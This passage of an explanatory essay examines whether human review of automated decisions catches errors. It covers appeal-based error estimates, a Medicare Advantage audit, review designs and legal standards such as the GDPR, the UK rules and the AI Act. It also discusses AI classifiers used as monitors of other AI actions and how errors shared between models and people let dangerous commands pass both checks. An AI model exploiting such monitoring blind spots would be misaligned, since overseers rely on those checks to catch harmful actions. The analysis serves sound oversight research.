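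Finally, the platform must set its target in advance, for the same group of removals, and without deriving it from appeals. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned, its accuracy figure can never conflict with its appeal results. Agarwal and colleagues point out that EU law requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but not to commit to a target.

Staying below the target reversal rate is weak evidence that a platform makes few errors. YouTube users contested 2.9% of removals in the spring of 2020, so reversals would have stayed below a 3% target even if every removal had been wrong and every appeal had succeeded. A platform can also keep its reversal rate down by refusing more appeals.

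### The possible range for Medicare Advantage

If every successful appeal of a Medicare Advantage denial in 2024 corrected an error, at least 9.3% of all denials were wrong. The overall error rate depends mostly on how many of the 88.5% of denials that went unappealed were also wrong. The table counts every upheld denial as correct.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Total wrong if all successful appeals corrected errors | Total wrong if half of them did |
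|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 22.3% |
| 50% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| All | 97.8% | 93.1% |

The appeals data are compatible with every row. Some rows are much more plausible than others, since patients and doctors presumably let many denials stand because they were correct, but the data don't show how many. Finding out requires re-examining either every denial, as Michigan did with its unappealed fraud findings, or a random sample, in which unappealed denials would appear in proportion to their numbers.

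An auditor could also estimate the total number of errors with a method biologists use to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, take a second catch and estimate the population from the number of marked fish in it. The auditor would compare the errors found in an audit with those found through appeals. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method because an obvious error is more likely to turn up in both, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

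### What the random audit found

The HHS Office of Inspector General sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and could use 247 of them. Medical billing code specialists checked the denials against Medicare's coverage rules. If a case depended on medical need, doctors read the patient's records, and the office counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

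By this standard, 13.3% of the denials were wrong (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials within three months. Every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed was overturned. There were few such cases, but they suggest that wrong denials stood mostly because nobody appealed them.

The audit also gives a rough idea of how many reversals corrected an error. It found that 2.8% of denials were wrong and then reversed within three months. A year earlier, insurers across the programme overturned 5.7% of their denials on appeal. If that share was similar in 2019, about half of the successful appeals corrected an error. Because the sample is small, the true proportion could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all, and the 2.8% leaves out any reversals that may have come after three months.

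Of the denials still standing, about 11% were wrong. If the same was true of unappealed denials in 2024, roughly 14% to 19% of all denials that year would have been wrong, depending on how many successful appeals corrected real errors. This range is far narrower than the one from appeals alone, but it may be out of date. For coverage from 2024 onwards, a federal rule bars Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to cover less than traditional Medicare does, which may have prevented some mistakes of the kind the auditors found.

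Many of those mistakes came from insurers' own clinical criteria. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who could not walk safely with a cane. It had already supplied the cane and paid for only one such device every five years, a limit Medicare did not have. Officials at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told the auditors that insurers could add their own criteria as long as these were evidence-based and did not contradict Medicare's rules. The auditors could not tell whether CMS would consider some of the denials improper. An auditor who accepted the insurers' criteria would have reported a lower error rate from the same files.

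A random sample can also expose a fault that affects many cases. The audit separately examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. One refusal involved a $108 claim for physical therapy. When the auditors asked for the file, the insurer discovered that its software had selected the wrong tax number for the provider and failed to send the claim to a person for review. The same fault may have affected 163 other claims.

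### When auditors share the system's mistakes

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for auditors who misunderstand the rules. If Michigan's agency had audited a random sample of its fraud findings while still accepting averaged wages, it would probably have approved most of them, and a larger sample would only have made the wrong estimate look more precise. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform's software, appeal reviewers and auditors often share a rulebook, training and tools. Developers can make the problem worse by tuning the software on the cases auditors use to test it.

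Evidence from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals also gives reason for caution. The Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for quality review. A 2019 study by Ames and others, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, used this random selection to show that the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back from the courts. The reviewers may have missed the same problems as the people who wrote the decisions, or they may have applied a different standard from the judges.

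Comparing an audit with appeals can reveal some bad audits. If auditors conclude that at most 2% of removals were wrong, but the platform has already reversed 3% of them, either the audit or the reversal count is probably faulty. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this comparison cannot test the platform's decisions. When decisions get worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the audit's upper limit rises too, so the comparison does not reveal the decline. It also does not reveal errors that occur because auditors and appeal reviewers misread a rule in the same way, since neither count includes them.

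## Designs that keep review from becoming a formality

An operator that knows its error rate still has to get its reviewers to catch the errors. Designers have tried to do this by changing what happens when no reviewer acts, what reviewers see first, how many cases they handle and what they are held accountable for. Researchers have tested few of these designs on provisional actions, and most of the evidence again comes from software that only gives advice.

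### Actions that lapse unless someone confirms them

An engineer who changes the settings of a remote network router can accidentally cut the connection needed to correct the mistake. Juniper Networks routers therefore have a command called "commit confirmed", which applies the new settings at once but restores the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. An engineer who has lost the connection cannot confirm, so the router returns to its old settings.

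Under this design, the action lapses if the reviewer does nothing, so the default effect favors reversal. Similarly, once an uploader disputes a YouTube Content ID claim, the claim expires if the copyright owner does not respond.

Confirming a change on a router also tests it, since an engineer who can confirm must still have a working connection. Confirming the removal of a post involves no such test. Moderators with a long queue and a deadline might confirm every removal to keep it from lapsing. No published trial appears to have compared the two defaults for moderation, benefits or insurance.

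The main drawback of letting unreviewed actions expire is that correct ones expire too. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 50 of them wrongly, and its reviewers reach 800 before the deadline. If the other 200 have the same error rate, the platform restores 190 posts that broke its rules to correct 10 errors. That might be acceptable for mild insults but not for images of child abuse. The reversal rate also becomes harder to interpret, because it depends on how many reviewers were working.

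### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

Reviewers can record their own decision first, then see the system's answer and revise if they wish. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people online, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. One group decided before seeing the suggestion, another had to click to see it, and a third had to wait for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

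People followed wrong suggestions less often with the three designs that slowed them down than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still followed some. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its review screen by asking staff which one they liked could pick the least effective.

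Professionals responded less favourably. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first did not make them slower.

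Having reviewers agree with the system less often is an improvement only if the system is wrong often enough. Suppose that having reviewers decide first raises the share of wrong actions they reverse from 30% to 50%, but also raises the share of correct actions they reverse from 5% to 10%. Among 1,000 actions of which 100 are wrong, reviewers would correct 20 more errors and create 45 more. With these invented figures, the design reduces total errors only if more than one action in five is wrong. It could still be worthwhile at a lower error rate if a missed error does much more harm than a mistaken reversal.

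For work that is not urgent, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, partly to detect automation bias. An organisation could then count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer after seeing the system's wrong one. With provisional actions, reviewers would also need to make that first decision without knowing what the system had done. A platform can show a moderator a post without mentioning that software removed it, but an official handling a complaint about a stopped benefit will know the outcome from the complaint itself.

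### Planting known errors

Airport security staff search X-ray images for weapons that rarely appear. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" in *Human review*, its guide for technical and compliance staff. An organisation would deliberately give reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

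Planted errors might improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to counter the low-prevalence effect, and most failed. Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback worked, and volunteers continued to search well afterwards when targets were rare and they received no feedback. This supports giving reviewers occasional batches full of known errors more than it supports scattering a few through a day's work.

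Planted errors also allow an estimate of the real ones:

real errors put before reviewers = real errors reversed ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 20% of the planted errors and reverse 40 real ones, the actions they reviewed contained about 200 real errors, of which about 160 remain uncorrected. This estimate assumes that real and planted errors are equally hard to spot. The table shows how the estimate changes if they are not.

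| Actual catch rate for real errors | Real errors put before reviewers | Left standing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 360 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |

Planted errors are likely to be too easy to spot, because whoever writes them has to be sure that they are errors. The reviewers' catch rate will then look too high, and the estimate of real errors will be too low. Reusing mistakes found on appeal does not fully solve this, since people are more likely to appeal the obvious ones.

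The 20% is also subject to chance. If it comes from 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, which would put the number of real errors between about 140 and 300. Planting 1,000 errors would narrow the range considerably but take ten times as much of the reviewers' time. The estimate also assumes that all 40 reversals were genuine corrections, and it leaves out errors in cases that no reviewer received.

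A planted error must not harm anyone. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, only the text on the tester's screen changed. A bank could invent a customer whose account was wrongly frozen, but a reviewer who looks up the customer and finds no history may recognise the test. Reviewers who learn to recognise the tests will do well on them without catching more real mistakes.

### Fewer, larger or riskier decisions

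Another approach is to send people fewer cases and give them more time for each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded or concentrating on borderline cases. These findings are based on participants' impressions rather than counts of the errors they caught.

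Some of the benefit may come from asking reviewers about larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual commands, though perhaps not always because the plan is wrong. A plan can also mislead the person who approves it, since the agent may depart from it and the person may not check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

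Choosing cases by risk can also help reviewers correct more errors than they would by reviewing every action. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, and a risk score selects 1,000 that include 60 of the errors. If reviewers check only those 1,000, 6% of their cases are wrong instead of 1%, and they have ten times as long for each case. If their catch rate rises from 30% to 70%, they will correct 42 errors instead of 30.

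But in this example, 40 errors never reach a person. The score may also be least useful where it matters most, because a system can misjudge a case with high confidence, as Meta's classifier did with the Al-Shifa video. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in an unusual situation. An operator that reviews only the cases its software flags as doubtful needs to check a random sample of the rest to learn what the software is missing.

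### Reasons for agreeing, and answering for accuracy

If reviewers must give a reason whether they agree or disagree, agreeing is no longer the easier choice. Cigna's doctors could not have refused claims in 1.2 seconds each if they had had to write their own reasons. However, reviewers can paste in a stock sentence saying they considered all the evidence, which looks the same whether or not they did.

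There is better evidence for making people accountable for the quality of their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task like the one in their 1999 study. Participants held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not held accountable. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not bring the same improvement.

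Reviewers who have the right to override a system may still have good reason not to. Many are judged on speed. According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. In Poland, some local managers who feared scrutiny from above discouraged or forbade clerks from changing the profiles of unemployed people.

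Who decides what counts as accurate also matters. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Making such reviewers accountable to an employer with the wrong goals would probably make them more careful to serve those goals.

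Accountability has another drawback if managers blame reviewers for whatever goes wrong. In its guide, the ICO asks organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. If managers examine that log only after an override turns out badly, staff will learn that agreeing with the AI is safer. The ICO also recommends recording what reviewers considered when making their final decisions, which would cover agreements too.

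### A second AI as the first reviewer

A second AI can check every action before it takes effect, and it does not tire. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers refused. The main risk is that the reviewing system makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

If two systems each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second system misses half of what the first one missed, 10% get through, and if both miss the same errors, 20% do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the more accurate models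 made similar errors even when they differed in both. Using an AI reviewer from a different company therefore only partly solves the problem.

People and software can also miss the same dangers. Anthropic's testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The second figure comes from six refusals, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

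A second reviewer is more useful if it has different information. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a decision. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, each person judges the case without knowing what the other decided, which prevents the first judgment from influencing the second. An AI reviewer could work the same way, judging the case from the original records without seeing the first system's reasoning.

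Adding an AI reviewer also changes the human's job. If 10,000 actions contain 100 errors and the AI blocks 89 of them, a person who checks the remaining actions will find about one error in every 900. Few people would stay alert for long. A human reviewer's time is probably better spent checking the actions the AI blocked, to correct its false alarms, and a small random sample of those it allowed.

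### Random quality review

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed the quality of a random selection of its draft decisions. When staff lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. Ames and colleagues (2019) examined records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review made no appreciable difference to how cases fared in the courts.

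Internal records pointed to a conflict of interest as the reason. The Board also used the programme to measure its own accuracy, and a narrow definition of error made the Board look more accurate while leaving reviewers less to correct. An office that reports its own error rate has an incentive to find few errors, even if everyone in it is honest. The Board's judges were people, so the study is not direct evidence about software, but a platform that audits its own removals faces the same conflict.

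Random review can still measure errors well. The inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage denials, conducted by auditors who did not work for the insurers, found many errors that appeals had missed. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the US Department of Labor has kept comparable records on the accuracy of denied claims since 2001, so such reviews can become routine.

Reviewing a 5% sample of cases can directly correct no more than about 5% of the errors. The EDPS adds that reviewers see the cases only after the harm may have happened, and that people outside the sample get no help. Larger gains depend on using the results to fix the system or retrain the staff.

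The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Reviewers find more errors this way for the same effort, but the operator must correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate. If high-risk cases are ten times as likely to enter the sample, each should count for a tenth as much in the estimate. Otherwise the system will appear less accurate than it is.

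### What the law counts as real review

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software decides, so European guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš explained in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023).

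The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and Uber said two employees then investigated and made the final decision. In 2021, a lower court had accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

Uber had not shown the appeal court that its employees' work was much more than a purely symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court therefore treated three of the four account closures as solely automated. It decided differently on the fourth because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains.

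This requires the company to show that a person was involved, and a reviewer who approves decisions without examining them leaves little evidence of that. But the court did not measure how well Uber's employees caught mistakes. An interview is good evidence that somebody looked at the case, but weaker evidence that the driver could have changed the result.

A later case against Uber concerned provisional actions more directly. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. It considered even temporary suspensions to have a significant effect,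 because suspended drivers cannot earn money.

Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It plans to appeal (Reuters, *Netherlands*, 2026). If the decision is upheld, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by promising to review an action soon afterwards.

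British law has since moved away from the EU's. Under changes that took effect on 5 February 2026, most automated decisions are allowed if the organisation provides safeguards, including a way to contest them and obtain human intervention. The test of whether a decision is solely automated is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, sets out what this requires. The reviewer should:

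- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the relevant information behind the decision.

The draft applies these criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. By that standard, a provisional action with a significant effect is solely automated, however carefully somebody reviews it later. For example, the guidance says that freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision. A bank may still freeze accounts automatically, but it must offer the safeguards and cannot count a later review as meaningful involvement in the original decision.

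The ICO found that many employers misjudged whether their decisions were solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which software sorted job applicants into red, amber and green. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score but studied mainly the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button. Two people applying for the same job can therefore receive different kinds of decision. The guidance is not yet final, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

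Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a system could have every required control even if its reviewers seldom notice errors.

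Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Social media moderation is not a listed field, so Article 14 will not cover most of the removals for which Europe has the best reversal figures.

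### Whether oversight rules legitimise faulty systems

Rules that require human review could do harm if the review does not work. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, so the policies give governments a false sense of security about systems they might otherwise have rejected. When such a system makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

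Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency would then have to publish the justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the system could be used. Green argues that adding a reviewer does not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, but does not want agencies to ban all algorithms or simply remove human reviewers.

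The evidence for the first fault is strong but not uniform. False ratings misled radiologists, and testers approved dangerous commands, which supports Green. But the Allegheny call workers, who had the original records and time to read them, compensated for many faulty scores. The second fault is harder to establish because it depends on whether governments would have rejected or improved their systems if they had not been able to promise human review, and the survey of policies does not show this.

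Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight fails easily and may sometimes be beyond human ability, but think that better organisation can make it work in other cases. They would divide oversight among people who check individual outputs, developers who look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. For example, an investigator in Michigan might accept an averaged wage in every file, while someone who compared thousands of findings with employers' weekly records could discover that the averaging rule was wrong. They offer a framework rather than trial results, and say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

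The legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. Under Laux's proposal, which the EDPS calls "institutionalised distrust", overseers would rotate, several people would decide together and those affected could go to court. Organisations would have to justify using a system and publish their reviewers' test results. Green's remedy is similar, but differs mainly in making public approval a condition of using the system at all.

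Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI for long periods lose some of the skills they need to do it well, because they practise the underlying work less often. They recommend rotating staff, preserving time for unaided work and adding deliberate pauses at important steps. If they are right, reviewers who pass a test in a system's first year may not pass it in the fifth, so the operator would have to keep testing them.

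Green's alternative can also fail, because it relies on officials to justify their systems honestly and on the public to notice when they do not. Some of the officials behind Robodebt may have known that averaging was unlawful. But Green's rules would have required the department to publish its justification before sending the first letter, whereas the tribunal's rulings against averaging stayed private.
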